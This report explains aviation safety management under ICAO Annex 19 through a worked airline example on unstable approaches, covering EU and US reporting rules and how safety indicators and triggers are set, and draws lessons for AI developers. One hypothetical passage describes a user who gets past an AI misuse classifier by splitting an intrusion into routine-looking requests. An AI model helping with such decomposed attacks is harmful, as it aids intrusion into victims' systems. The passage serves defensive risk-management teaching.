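# Aviation's safety assurance loop as a model for AI developers

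## What is a safety management system, and why compare AI developers with airlines?

A safety management system (SMS) is the organised set of policies, processes and responsibilities an aviation organisation uses to manage safety risk. Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and airports all run one. Their staff write down what could go wrong, judge how likely and how bad it would be, and put measures in place against it. They then use evidence from daily operations to check whether those measures work, and the organisation must change any that don't.

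AI developers face a task that looks similar to an airline's. They release a system to people they don't know, and some of those people use it to do harm. The developer then learns things about the harm that it did not know when it chose the system's safeguards. The comparison with aviation depends on whether the developer uses that knowledge to revisit those safeguards. Aviation has had a single body of international rules on this kind of feedback since 2013.

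### ICAO and the force of its rules

The rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Chicago Convention of 1944 established ICAO, according to *Setting the Standards*, an article on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation. ICAO became a specialised agency of the United Nations in 1947 and now serves 193 countries. Its technical rules are in 19 Annexes to the Convention, on subjects such as personnel licensing, the operation of aircraft and accident investigation. The Annexes and five companion sets of procedures contain over 12,000 "Standards and Recommended Practices", according to ICAO's catalogue page *Annexes*. Annex 19 covers safety management.

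ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), the letter that sent governments the newest version of the Annex, distinguishes Standards from Recommended Practices by how strongly they bind States. A Standard is a specification whose uniform application is considered necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation. States "will conform" to it, and a State that cannot must notify ICAO. A Recommended Practice is considered only desirable, and States "will endeavour to conform" to it. In an Annex, "shall" marks a Standard and "should" marks a Recommended Practice. Explanatory notes carry no obligation, but appendices do, including the one that contains the whole framework for an SMS.

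ICAO's Standards are less binding than the word "necessary" suggests. In the same letter, ICAO describes them as having "a conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a State only to the extent that the State has not notified ICAO of a difference under Article 38 of the Convention. A State may file a difference because its own rule is stricter, achieves the same end by other means, or is weaker, or because it has no such rule. ICAO then makes the notice available to the other States. This system depends on States filing promptly, and ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly noted that the timeliness of the notices "is not entirely satisfactory".

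ICAO does not police companies either. A typical Standard in Annex 19 begins "States shall", and each State must then write its own regulations and enforce them on the organisations under its authority. ICAO says its audits cover a government's legislation, resources and capacities, but not airlines, airports or other operators. An airline answers to a national aviation authority for its SMS.

### From accident reports to continuous risk management

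ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the guidance that accompanies Annex 19, divides the history of aviation safety into four rough eras. Until the late 1960s, investigators looked for the causes of accidents mostly in the machine, and engineers improved the parts that had failed. By the 1950s accidents were becoming less frequent, and safety work had widened to include regulation and compliance checks. From the early 1970s attention turned to human error, usually by one individual. The mid-1990s brought the idea of the "organizational accident", in which a company's culture and policies help explain why its defences failed. Since about 2000 the focus has widened again to include the points where one organisation's work meets another's.

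Two ideas in the manual help explain why investigation and compliance checks came to seem insufficient. In James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, a system's defences are like slices with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason calls some of these holes latent conditions. These conditions do no harm until circumstances expose them, and managers far from the runway may have created them years earlier with good intentions. An inspector with a list of rules can easily miss them, and an investigation begins only after the damage is done.

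The other idea is Scott Snook's "practical drift". Designers plan a task for ideal conditions. Staff then find that equipment does not behave as predicted and that they cannot carry out some procedures as written, so they adapt. Their adaptations keep the operation running but may also bypass the controls. Snook holds that this drift is inevitable, however careful the design. If he is right, a control that worked on the first day can stop working without anyone deciding to change it, and the organisation will find out only if it keeps checking.

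There is a plainer reason too. Accident investigation needs accidents, and a safer industry has fewer of them to learn from.

Safety management builds on the traditional compliance-based approach and does not replace it. ICAO credits the traditional approach with aviation's existing safety record and tells States to keep it as the foundation. ICAO also writes that the organisations that have adopted safety management "are reaping the safety benefits", but it gives no figures, so the claim is uncertain for now.

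### How Annex 19 came about

Before 2013, the international rules on safety management were spread across Annexes on licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness, air traffic services, accident investigation and aerodromes. Two conferences in Montréal, in 2006 and 2010, recommended a separate Annex on safety management, and ICAO set up a Safety Management Panel to help develop it. ICAO's Council adopted the first edition, which mostly gathered and rearranged existing rules, on 25 February 2013, and it applied from 14 November of that year.

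The first amendment made more substantial changes. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 1 to Annex 19* (2016) records that the Council adopted it on 2 March 2016 and made it applicable from 7 November 2019. The amendment extended the SMS requirement to organisations that design or make engines and propellers, and it strengthened the protection of safety information. It also turned guidance on that protection, which States had been free to ignore, into Standards and Recommended Practices.

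The ICAO Council adopted Amendment 2 on 23 June 2025. The amendment was to take effect on 4 November 2025 unless a majority of States disapproved, and it applies from 26 November 2026. It adds new kinds of organisation, including international operators of remotely piloted aircraft, and revises the SMS provisions. ICAO has also published an accompanying *Safety Intelligence Manual* on how to collect, analyse and share safety data.

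The process is slow. Amendment 1 took three years and eight months to go from adoption to application, and Amendment 2 takes seventeen months, because governments need time to change their own regulations. Even then, ICAO expects the industry to need two to five years to implement the revised provisions on measuring safety performance.

### What an SMS contains, and who must have one

Annex 19 sets a minimum of four components, divided into twelve elements. The titles below are those of Amendment 2.

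| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety policy, objectives and resources | 1.1 Management commitment<br>1.2 Safety accountability and responsibilities<br>1.3 Appointment of key safety personnel<br>1.4 Coordination of emergency response planning<br>1.5 SMS documentation |
| 2. Safety risk management | 2.1 Hazard identification<br>2.2 Safety risk assessment and mitigation |
| 3. Safety assurance | 3.1 Safety performance measurement and monitoring<br>3.2 The management of change<br>3.3 Continual improvement of the SMS |
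| 4. Safety promotion | 4.1 Training and education<br>4.2 Safety communication |

The first component defines responsibility for safety. Every organisation must name a single accountable executive, who answers for the SMS regardless of other duties and cannot delegate that obligation. It must also appoint a safety manager to run the system and define which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable. The fourth component ensures that staff can do their part and know why a procedure has changed.

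Most of what follows concerns the two middle components. In safety risk management, people identify hazards, assess the risks and choose measures to control them. In safety assurance, they track the organisation's safety performance and check whether those measures work. Annex 19 has no single name for the process of using evidence from operations to update the list of hazards and change a measure, so this report calls it the "assurance loop".

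ICAO calls the organisations that must run an SMS "service providers". Under Annex 19 as amended, States must require one from:

- training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of aircraft operations;
- airlines and other operators of aeroplanes or helicopters in international commercial transport;
- certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international operations (new in Amendment 2);
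- approved maintenance organisations that serve either kind of operator (for remotely piloted aircraft, new in Amendment 2);
- organisations that design or manufacture aircraft, engines or propellers;
- air traffic service providers;
- operators of certified aerodromes and, new in Amendment 2, of certified heliports.

The State of registry sets separate criteria for private operators of large or turbojet aeroplanes on international flights. States may also extend the SMS requirement to other sectors, such as ground handling. A service provider cannot avoid the requirement by hiring a contractor that needs no SMS, because under the manual the provider's own SMS covers the hazards that the contractor brings in.

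### The vocabulary, through a crosswind

ICAO's manual explains its basic terms using the example of a fifteen-knot wind (about 28 kilometres per hour). The wind improves take-off and landing when it blows straight down the runway, but as a crosswind it can make an aircraft unstable, and the pilot can lose lateral control and run off the side of the runway.

The crosswind is the **hazard**, and running off the runway is a possible consequence. Annex 19 defines a hazard as any condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident. ICAO warns that people often confuse hazards with their consequences. One hazard can have many consequences, from uncomfortable passengers to deaths, and a company that lists "running off the runway" as its hazard has not yet asked what would cause that.

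**Safety risk** is the "predicted probability and severity of the consequences or outcomes of a hazard". The same crosswind carries a greater risk on a narrow, icy runway than on a wide, dry one. A **risk control** is a measure that lowers the probability or the severity. An airline might forbid landings above a certain crosswind, with a lower limit for wet runways, and train its pilots in a simulator. Both measures lower the probability, while clear, level ground beside the runway would reduce the severity. ICAO observes that lowering the probability is easier and more common.

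An **occurrence** is the event itself. ICAO classes an occurrence as an accident if somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains significant structural damage, or the aircraft disappears. Any other occurrence that affects or could affect the safety of operation is an incident. Suppose a gust pushes a landing aircraft towards the runway's edge and the pilot recovers. Nobody is hurt, but the pilot's **occurrence report** gives the airline information about its crosswind limit that it would otherwise get from a more serious occurrence.

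The **hazard register** is the maintained list of known hazards, their assessed risks and their controls. It typically also records each hazard's possible consequences, when and where it applies, and who identified it and when. ICAO recommends a register so that an organisation keeps track of the hazards it already knows about. When the pilot's report comes in, the safety staff can check whether crosswind is already on the list and what they did about it. Here they would find an entry with a limit, and the report would be some evidence that the limit may be too high.

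These definitions and examples are stable, but the manual's fourth edition, the source of the example, predates Amendment 2. ICAO planned a fifth edition for the end of 2025, but its web page for the manual still shows the fourth.

### The same vocabulary for misuse of an AI system

A hypothetical AI developer sells access to a model that can write and run computer code. Before releasing it, the staff write a **threat model**, a description of who might misuse the system, how, with what resources and to what effect. Theirs describes a small-time fraudster with no technical training who wants convincing scam emails. The worst effect they foresee is modest losses for individual victims.

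The developer counters this threat with **safeguards**, the AI developer's term for risk controls against misuse. One is a classifier, a smaller second model that screens requests and blocks those that resemble fraud. Another limits how many accounts a user can open with one payment card. The developer records the threat, the assessment and the safeguards in the **risk register**, its equivalent of the airline's hazard register.

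Three months later an investigator on the abuse team notices an odd account. Its owner has been using the model to break into the payroll systems of small firms, one after another. The owner split the work into requests that each looked like routine system administration, and the classifier let every one of them through. The investigator has a **misuse finding**: evidence that someone deliberately used, or tried to use, a deployed AI system to cause harm. (The wind, of course, intends nothing. ICAO draws the line between safety and security at exactly this point, and puts malicious, intentional acts under security.)

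The investigator rightly bans the account, which may well stop this person, at least until he or she opens another. But the finding contradicts the risk register in several places. The threat model describes someone who writes emails, but this person broke into computer systems. The assessment lists modest losses to individuals, but whole payrolls were at stake. The register lists the classifier as a working safeguard, but it blocked nothing. Banning the account corrects none of these entries, so the colleagues who plan the next release will still be relying on the description of a small-time fraudster when they decide how much protection the new model needs.

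A developer can therefore detect misuse and act on it promptly, yet leave its risk assessment unchanged. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the investigator's job is to find and stop abuse, and the people responsible for the risk register may never hear of the case. An airline could make the same mistake by retraining the pilot who nearly left the runway but keeping the crosswind limit that allowed the landing. Annex 19 would require more of the airline, because a service provider must also have the means to "validate the effectiveness of safety risk controls", and the crosswind limit is one of those controls.

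## How does a report from the field change a risk control?

The investigator at the AI company banned an account, but the risk register did not change. An airline has a process for using such a finding to update the register, although Annex 19 describes some parts of that process better than others. The example below is hypothetical, including its numbers, but its steps follow Annex 19 and ICAO's guidance.

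An airline lands at a coastal airport about 200 times a month. It requires every aircraft to be stable by 1,000 feet above the runway, which means on the right path, at the right speed, and with wheels and flaps set for landing. An approach that doesn't meet this requirement is an **unstable approach**, and the crew must go around (break off the landing and climb away). Most unstable approaches still end in an ordinary landing, but an aircraft that comes in too high or too fast may touch down late and run off the end of the runway. The airline usually has about four unstable approaches a month at this airport, but in May it has fourteen.

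The table lists each step, the element of Annex 19's SMS framework (Appendix 2) that covers it, the record it produces and the person who decides.

| Step | Element | Record | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2.1 | Occurrence report, flight-data event | The pilot, who chooses to report |
| Triage | 2.1 | Triage note, investigation file | Safety manager |
| Match against the hazard register | 2.1 | New or corrected register entry | Safety manager |
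| Reassessment | 2.2 | Safety risk assessment | A manager with authority to accept that level of risk |
| New control | 2.2 | Action plan with an owner and a review date | Head of flight operations |
| Check on the control | 3.1 | Indicator chart, audit report | Safety manager, then the accountable executive |
| Feedback | 4.2 | Reply to the reporter, notice to staff | Safety manager |
| Management of change | 3.2 | Change assessment and sign-off | The manager responsible for the change |
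| Review of the SMS itself | 3.3 | Minutes of the management review | Accountable executive |

Of the people in the last column, Annex 19 requires only the accountable executive, the safety manager and managers with authority to accept a risk. The rest is this airline's own arrangement.

The Annex 19 text used here comes from Amendment 2, and the guidance still comes from the fourth edition of the manual. A fifth edition was already on the agenda in *Proposals for Annex 19 Amendment 2 and supporting guidance material* (Panchal, 2022).

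### From a report to an investigation

On 12 May a first officer files a voluntary report. She writes that controllers kept the aircraft high, so the crew had to rush and touched down further along the runway than they liked. The software that screens the airline's flight-recorder data flags thirteen other approaches, most of which no pilot has reported. Element 2.1 requires the airline to identify hazards by "a combination of reactive and proactive methods". The airline needs both here because the flight data give the height and speed of every aircraft, but only the first officer's report mentions the controllers.

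Somebody then has to sort the incoming material. ICAO suggests that organisations with many reports do a quick risk assessment of each one on entry to decide how much investigation it deserves. It also suggests that they use a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, to make common issues easier to find, though it concedes that some hazards do not fit cleanly into any category. An analyst at this airline could easily file the first officer's report under "air traffic control" and the flight-data events under "aircraft handling", which would separate the events from the report that explains them.

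The airline next decides whether to investigate. State investigators handle accidents and serious incidents under a separate Annex, but the airline is responsible for looking into a series of untidy landings. ICAO accepts that an airline cannot investigate everything. It recommends defined trigger points, based on factors such as how bad the outcome could have been, whether there is a trend, what the airline could learn and whether it has the people. If a case doesn't meet them, the airline keeps the information for future reference. The first officer's report alone might well not have led to an investigation. But ICAO also lists an unexplained increase in safety-related events as a reason to look more closely, so the safety manager opens an investigation because there were fourteen approaches instead of four.

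She gives it to a captain from another fleet, because ICAO prefers investigators from outside the department concerned. He interviews the crews, sets out the sequence of events on each flight, searches for earlier cases and asks which existing controls should have prevented these. He finds that in April the air traffic service introduced a new arrival route, which keeps aircraft high for longer to reduce noise over a suburb. He also finds that only three of the fourteen crews went around, while the other eleven broke the airline's own rule by landing.

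### The register entry and the first new control

The hazard register already has an entry on late descents at this airport. It rates the risk as low, because controllers used to let aircraft descend early, and lists the go-around rule as the control. The investigation undermines both the rating and the control. The safety manager corrects the entry and marks the risk for reassessment.

The cause lies outside the airline. Under Amendment 2, element 2.1 now requires a process that identifies hazards "including hazards related to internal and external interfaces". An interface is a point where the work of one organisation or department meets another's. The 2018 manual already advised service providers to consider hazards at their interfaces with external organisations, so a careful airline would have looked there anyway, but the amendment turns that advice into a Standard. It also requires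 each SMS to be based on a system description that identifies the relevant interfaces, so this airline should have listed the air traffic service before anything went wrong. ICAO describes better collaboration between organisations as a key aspect of the change and expects the change to improve safety, but it offers no measurements to support this and could hardly have any yet.

Reassessment is the central step, though Annex 19 covers it in one sentence. Element 2.2 requires the airline to have a process for analysing, assessing and controlling the risks from its known hazards. The airline chooses the method in agreement with its regulator, and most airlines use some grid of probability and severity. ICAO advises airlines to use whatever data exist, rely on expert judgement where they don't, and involve the people who will have to work with the new control. At this airline, a small group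 that includes two pilots who fly the route concludes that an overrun has become too likely for the airline to carry on as before. The airline's own rules do not allow the head of flight operations to accept a risk at that level, so he has to reduce it.

He starts with the cheapest option, a notice. In it he tells crews to slow down and lower the wheels earlier at this airport, and reminds them of the go-around rule. Before issuing it, he must consider whether it could create new hazards, as ICAO warns that controls can. If an aircraft slows down early, the one behind may get too close. He asks the air traffic service, which sees no problem, and he issues the notice on 8 June.

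The register now names the fleet's chief pilot as the owner of this control and sets a review for the end of July. Appendix 2 requires the airline to identify the safety responsibilities of all its managers, but not to name an owner for each control. Naming one still seems well worth doing, because otherwise nobody in particular has to find out whether the notice works.

### Checking the control

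In July the airline has twelve unstable approaches at the airport, against fourteen in May.

Element 3.1 governs this check, and Amendment 2 rewrote it. The old text required the means to verify the organisation's safety performance and to validate the effectiveness of its risk controls. Under the new text the airline must establish means to:

- measure and monitor its safety performance;
- measure and monitor its progress towards its safety objectives;
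- validate the effectiveness of its safety risk controls.

Airlines already had to validate their controls, so the last item is not new. The amendment adds a separate duty to track progress towards objectives and replaces "verify" with a clearer requirement to measure. If this airline aims to reduce runway overruns, it must now be able to show whether it is making progress, and a record of the notices it issued is not enough.

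ICAO's manual calls for a combination of internal audits and safety performance indicators (the metrics by which an organisation tracks its safety). In this case, either one alone would mislead. The indicator, unstable approaches per 100 landings, has fallen only from seven to six, which could mean that the notice does not help or that crews have not read it. An auditor from outside flight operations checks thirty flights and finds that on twenty-eight of them the crew slowed down and lowered the wheels as instructed. Crews are therefore following the notice but still arriving too high.

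If the auditor had found that most crews ignored the notice, the airline would have had a different and possibly more awkward problem. People may ignore a procedure because they are careless or because they don't have time to follow it. ICAO separates these matters in its audit questions. One set covers whether the procedure exists, whether it is in use and whether everyone follows it consistently. Another covers whether users understand it and whether it achieves its purpose. A company that uses only the first set can get a perfect audit result for a control that doesn't work.

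### What must happen when a control fails?

Appendix 2 of Annex 19 does not explicitly require an airline to take a failed control back to risk assessment. Element 3.1 requires the means to find out that a control is ineffective, and element 2.2 requires a process to control risk, but no sentence connects the two. An airline that charted its failed notice every month and did nothing more would be hard to fault under element 3.1 alone. ICAO plainly intends the connection, and its guidance makes it, though mostly as an option. Organisations "may" address a degraded control through risk management, and a check on effectiveness "may" lead them to a different control. The wording is firmest for audits, where the causes of any non-compliance "should" feed into risk management.

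American law closes the gap. The text is in eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* (2015), the online version of the rule under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees SMSs. As it stood on 11 August 2026, the rule set out the return path in steps:

1. Section 5.71 requires the organisation to collect data from at least eight kinds of source, including audits, investigations, a confidential employee reporting system and monitoring of the operating environment for changes. It must also analyse what it collects.
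2. Section 5.73(a) requires it to assess its safety performance against its objectives, with reviews by the accountable executive. The assessment must identify ineffective controls, new hazards and changes that may bring new hazards.
3. Section 5.73(b) provides that if the assessment identifies an ineffective control or a new hazard, the organisation "must use the safety risk management process".
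4. Section 5.51(d), in the part of the rule on risk management, lists the same findings among the things to which that process applies, so the two halves of the rule refer to each other.

Under *14 C.F.R. § 5.75*, the organisation must also have processes to correct the deficiencies its assessments identify. The 1 January edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) already had this provision but addressed it to "the certificate holder". An amendment to Part 5 that April changed this to any person required to have an SMS. The rule now also covers charter operators, air-tour operators and many manufacturers, and those already in business have until 28 May 2027 to put an SMS in place.

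Section 5.73(a) also requires the organisation to ensure that people comply with its controls, but 5.73(b) does not include non-compliance among the findings that must go back to risk management. The eleven crews who landed when they should have gone around appear to be a compliance matter, which the airline would have to correct under 5.75 and could correct by disciplining or retraining them. That is defensible, because a rule can be sound even when somebody breaks it. But when eleven crews out of fourteen break the same rule, the more likely explanation is that it no longer fits the operation, and the airline should then treat the control as ineffective. Part 5 allows the airline to do this but does not require it, and retraining the crews is easier than reassessing the risk.

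The American rule, Part 5, also does not define "ineffective" or set a deadline for correcting the problem. It does improve on Annex 19 by requiring an airline that finds a control does not work to do more than record the finding. The finding also reaches someone who can act on it, because Part 5 requires an accountable executive who controls the operation's money and staff. That executive must regularly review safety performance and direct action where it is substandard.

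In August the case goes back to the group that assessed it in May. The pilots point out that early braking cannot make up for a descent that begins too late, and that only the air traffic service can let aircraft down sooner. The new control therefore has to come from another organisation. In the United States the airline would have to notify that organisation, because section 5.57 requires notice of a hazard to any "interfacing person" that could address it. Organisations under Part 5 must investigate such notices, but Part 5 does not cover air traffic services or airports, so the rule would not oblige the air traffic service to act. Annex 19 partly fills this gap, because it requires an air traffic service to have an SMS and now to look for hazards at its interfaces.

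The service agrees to start descents earlier from mid-September. In October the airline counts five unstable approaches. The register lists the earlier descent as the control and names the head of flight operations as its monitor rather than its owner, because the procedure belongs to the service.

The safety manager should also reply to the first officer. ICAO says that anyone who submits a safety report should hear what the organisation decided or did about it, partly because people who hear nothing stop reporting. Element 4.2 of the Annex also requires the organisation to explain to staff in general why it has taken a safety measure or changed a procedure. A pilot who knows that the wheels come down early because of the arrival route can tell when that reason no longer applies.

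### How long may it take?

Five months passed between the first officer's report and the October count. Annex 19 sets no limit on this. European law does, for part of the process. Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires every organisation it covers to analyse the occurrences it collects, identify the hazards behind them and determine any corrective or preventive action. Where the analysis of reported occurrences reveals an actual or potential safety risk, these deadlines apply:

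| What the organisation must send to its authority | Deadline, counted from the reporter's notification | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary results of the analysis, if any, and any action to be taken | 30 days | 11 June |
| Final results, where required | As soon as available and, in principle, within three months | 12 August |

An airline normally reports to its national authority. Organisations that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified or approved report to EASA under the same deadlines.

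The airline in the example could meet both deadlines and still have a control that does not work. It could report a cause and a notice to crews on 11 June, then send a complete analysis on 12 August and report that the notice had failed. The deadlines cover the analysis. For the action itself, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires only that the organisation implement it "in a timely manner" and have a process to monitor whether it is effective. This flexibility is reasonable, because a new procedure may take a week and a redesigned part several years, but it means that an organisation can meet the deadlines and still be slow to act. The deadlines also suit single events better than patterns, because they run from when a reporter notifies an occurrence, and a trend in flight data has no reporter and no obvious first day.

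Under EASA's guidance, companies that hold an aircraft's design approval should include in the 30-day report their first findings, any containment measures already in place, and a risk assessment supporting the view that the product can be operated safely until the final correction is ready. It makes sense to ask for this assessment early because a thorough investigation takes time, and someone has decided, perhaps without realizing it, that the aircraft can keep flying in the meantime.

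An assessment of the Regulation published on EU Monitor found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day deadline, although many in the industry called it too short. It also found that the Regulation had otherwise changed little, because organisations with an SMS already had to do the analysis.

When a risk control fails, European law differs from American law in that an outside authority can also reopen the case. Article 13 does not explicitly require the organisation to repeat its risk assessment, but it gives the authority access to the analysis and requires it to monitor the action taken. If the authority concludes that the action is inappropriate to the problem, it must ensure that the organisation takes additional action. The American rule requires the airline to reopen its own case, which puts less pressure on a reluctant organisation than outside review does.

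### Change as the second way into the loop

The airline could have found the hazard without waiting for fourteen bad approaches. The hazard was the new arrival route, which the air traffic service introduced in April. If the airline had examined the change beforehand, someone with a chart and a calculator could have seen that aircraft would arrive too high.

Element 3.2 of Annex 19, the management of change, requires the airline to have a process for identifying changes that may affect the level of safety risk in its services and for managing the resulting risks. This includes changes made by others as well as the airline's own. ICAO's manual lists changes in the operating environment and at interfaces with external organisations, alongside expansion, new equipment, restructuring and the loss of key personnel. A change may introduce a new hazard or weaken a control that had worked well, sometimes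 in a seemingly unrelated part of the operation. The new route did both, because it made late descents routine and crews then had to apply a go-around rule they had seldom needed.

The process in the manual is roughly as follows. The organisation describes the change and the reasons for it, works out who and what it will affect, and identifies the hazards, including any effect on existing controls. It then plans who will do what, and by when. The person with overall responsibility for the change signs to confirm that it is safe to implement. Finally, the organisation plans how it will follow up and test the assumptions it made. This is the same risk assessment that a report would have triggered, but the organisation does it earlier and with less evidence.

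An organisation cannot put every small change, such as a new form, through the formal process, so ICAO tells it to define which changes trigger that process. But ICAO also warns that small changes often go unnoticed and can have a considerable cumulative effect, which is a problem for any threshold. It therefore recommends reviewing the system description regularly, so that someone compares the current operation with the organisation's last description of it. That seems right, though it depends on people doing a dull task well when nothing has gone wrong.

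American law divides the matter differently. Section 5.51 of Part 5 requires risk management for new systems, revisions of existing systems and new operational procedures, all of which sound like things the airline does itself. Changes made by others fit more naturally under safety assurance, which requires the airline to monitor its operating environment and identify changes that may introduce hazards. The airline would probably identify an arrival route redrawn by someone else this way, perhaps later than it should. Under either system, the airline's own notice to crews was also a change, so the airline had to assess it before issuing it, much as it would have assessed a new aircraft type, though less formally.

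Amendment 2 leaves the service provider's duty to manage change as it was, but ICAO now also says that States should have a process to manage changes at their own level, so that new risks stay under control. This is only a Recommended Practice. ICAO expects service providers to need one to two years to adapt their processes to coordination with the State.

The airline had a process for managing change, but it failed. The air traffic service had announced the new route in February to the airline's flight planning department, which updated its charts and told nobody else. Element 3.3 covers this kind of failure. It requires the airline to monitor and assess its SMS processes to maintain or continually improve the effectiveness of the SMS as a whole. This is separate from fixing the approaches to the coastal airport, which an airline could do without changing its SMS processes.

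ICAO advises against judging an SMS by its indicators alone and suggests adding audits, staff surveys and reviews by senior management. At the management review in November, the accountable executive asks why the February announcement never reached the safety manager. The minutes record two decisions. Flight planning will send every route change to the safety office before the new charts go out, and the analysts will add a category for approaches on which controllers kept the aircraft high.

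## How do safety indicators show that a control is failing?

The airline at the coastal airport learned that its notice to crews had failed because the rate of unstable approaches stayed at six per 100 landings, barely below the original seven. Someone had earlier decided to count unstable approaches, divide them by landings and check the result every month. If any of these choices had been different, the airline could have missed the failure.

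Annex 19 leaves those choices to the service provider. In Amendment 2, ICAO defines a safety performance indicator as a "metric used to measure and monitor" safety performance, including progress towards a safety objective. The practical advice is in the manual.

### Building an indicator

An indicator begins with a safety objective, a statement of the outcome the organisation wants. ICAO then asks the organisation to write down what the indicator measures, its purpose, its unit, who is responsible for it, where the data come from and how often somebody collects and analyses them. For an indicator that covers its whole network, the airline might write:

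| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety objective | Fewer aircraft running off the runway |
| What it measures | Approaches that are not stable at 1,000 feet |
| Purpose | To inform the head of flight operations whether crew training and the go-around rule are working |
| Unit and exposure | Unstable approaches per 1,000 landings |
| Data source | Flight-data recorders on all aircraft |
| Owner | A safety analyst for the data, the head of flight operations for any action |
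| Review interval | Results every month, the indicator itself every year |

The indicator's owner is the easiest entry to leave vague. ICAO wants the organisation to decide who collects, validates, monitors, reports and acts on the indicator. These people may work in different departments.

The unit needs a denominator, a measure of exposure to the risk, because a busy month produces more events than a quiet one. ICAO gives the example of an air traffic control unit that records three altitude busts (aircraft straying from their assigned height) in July and six in August. August looks twice as bad, but if traffic also doubled, the rate has not risen at all. (The manual concludes that the rate has fallen, which would require traffic to have more than doubled.)

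It is harder to decide how much of the operation an indicator should cover. Suppose the airline makes 10,000 landings a month and normally has 120 unstable approaches, or 12 per 1,000. In May the coastal airport had ten more than usual. Those ten raise the network's rate from 12 to 13, which few managers would notice, but they raise the airport's own rate from 20 to 70. A separate indicator for each airport makes such a jump easier to see, but small counts vary a lot by chance. If the coastal airport averages four unstable approaches a month and they occur independently, it will have seven or more in about one month in nine by chance alone. The probability of fourteen or more, as in May, is below one in ten thousand. The airline therefore had good reason to investigate in May, but a count of seven would have been only weak evidence of a problem.

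### Lagging, precursor and leading indicators

ICAO sorts indicators by how close they are to the accident. Its example is the runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway.

| Kind | ICAO's example | Use in checking a control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Runway excursions per 1,000 landings | Shows whether the harm still occurs | Excursions are rare |
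| Precursor | Unstable approaches per 1,000 landings | Shows whether the control works in daily operations | Fewer unstable approaches may not mean fewer excursions |
| Leading | Percentage of pilots trained in stabilised approaches | Shows whether the airline applies the control | Trained pilots may still fly unstable approaches |

A **lagging indicator** counts outcomes the organisation wants to avoid. A **precursor indicator** counts milder, more frequent events that can lead to those outcomes, such as unstable approaches. ICAO treats precursor indicators as a kind of lagging indicator because they count events that have already happened. A **leading indicator** measures what the organisation does to prevent the outcomes, such as training.

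Aviation has historically relied too much on accidents and serious incidents, which are easy to count and get attention. ICAO warns that an organisation with few of them may feel confident when it is "perilously close to an accident". The Kenya Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Safety Performance Management* (2023), adds that accident counts arrive too late to act on and don't reveal the underlying conditions. It also notes that once an organisation's defences have weakened, which accident happens is largely a matter of chance, so the organisation may spend its money on preventing that accident when the next one will be different.

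ICAO recommends combining all three kinds and choosing the lagging indicator first, then working back to its precursors. This is sensible because an organisation that starts from the data it already has will tend to measure whatever is convenient. But linking a precursor to a more serious event doesn't show that the two are correlated, although ICAO claims that it "ensures there is a clear correlation between the two". Only data can show whether fewer unstable approaches lead to fewer excursions, and one airline will rarely have enough excursions to tell.

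A failing control is easiest to see when the indicators conflict. At the coastal airport, the audit (a leading measure) showed that crews were generally following the notice, but unstable approaches (the precursor) hardly fell. KCAA treats such contradictions as a chance to learn, and suggests that the organisation may have described its operation wrongly or chosen poor indicators. Both are possible, but the airline should first consider the simpler explanation that the control doesn't work.

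An improvement should be questioned in the same way. ICAO describes an airport that repaints the markings on its apron, where aircraft park, and then has fewer collisions between vehicles. Fewer collisions are evidence for the new markings only if nothing else has changed. Unstable approaches at the coastal airport fell to five in October after the air traffic service let aircraft descend earlier, but October may also have been less windy. The airline could check by comparing the airport with nearby airports whose arrival routes stayed the same.

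### When is a number too high?

ICAO calls a preset value that starts an evaluation, a decision or corrective action a trigger. The manual offers one method for setting it, which KCAA repeats almost word for word in its national guidance. The organisation derives the trigger from the indicator's own history:

1. It takes the values from the preceding period and calculates their mean.
2. It calculates their standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely the values scatter around the mean. To do this it subtracts the mean from each value, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Because it divides by the full number of values, this is the "population" standard deviation.
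3. It adds one SD to the mean for a lower trigger and two for a higher one, and applies both to the next period.

Suppose the airline's network had monthly rates of 12, 10, 14, 11, 13 and 12 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. The mean is 12. The differences from it are 0, −2, 2, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. Dividing by six gives about 1.67, whose square root is about 1.29. The triggers for the next six months are therefore:

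- lower trigger: 12 + 1.29 ≈ 13.3
- higher trigger: 12 + (2 × 1.29) ≈ 14.6

A month at 14 crosses the lower trigger and a month at 15 crosses both. ICAO notes that trigger levels often correspond to different levels of management and urgency, so the safety manager might investigate a month at 14 and the accountable executive a month at 15. ICAO describes a trigger as a way to get the attention of decision makers, who may then act or not. Crossing one doesn't prove that a control has failed, but if the decision makers find that one has, the case should go back to risk assessment, as it did at the coastal airport in August.

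The lower trigger will produce many false alarms. One month in the airline's own history, the month at 14, is already above it. If monthly rates follow a bell-shaped curve, about one month in six will exceed the mean by more than one SD through chance alone, and about one in 44 by more than two. An airline that applies the lower trigger to twenty indicators should therefore expect roughly three false alarms a month. The higher trigger avoids most of these but also misses more real problems. The coastal airport's bad May would have crossed neither trigger, because it would have brought the network's rate only to 13.0.

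### What the triggers miss

A trigger is harder to reach when past rates have varied widely. Another airline might have had monthly rates of 6, 18, 9, 15, 4 and 20. Its mean is also 12, but its SD is about 6.03, so its higher trigger is about 24.1. Its rate could double from 12 to 24 without crossing that trigger. ICAO acknowledges that volatile data usually give a more generous trigger, but it doesn't dwell on the perverse result that an airline with an erratic operation, which probably needs more scrutiny, gets a weaker alarm.

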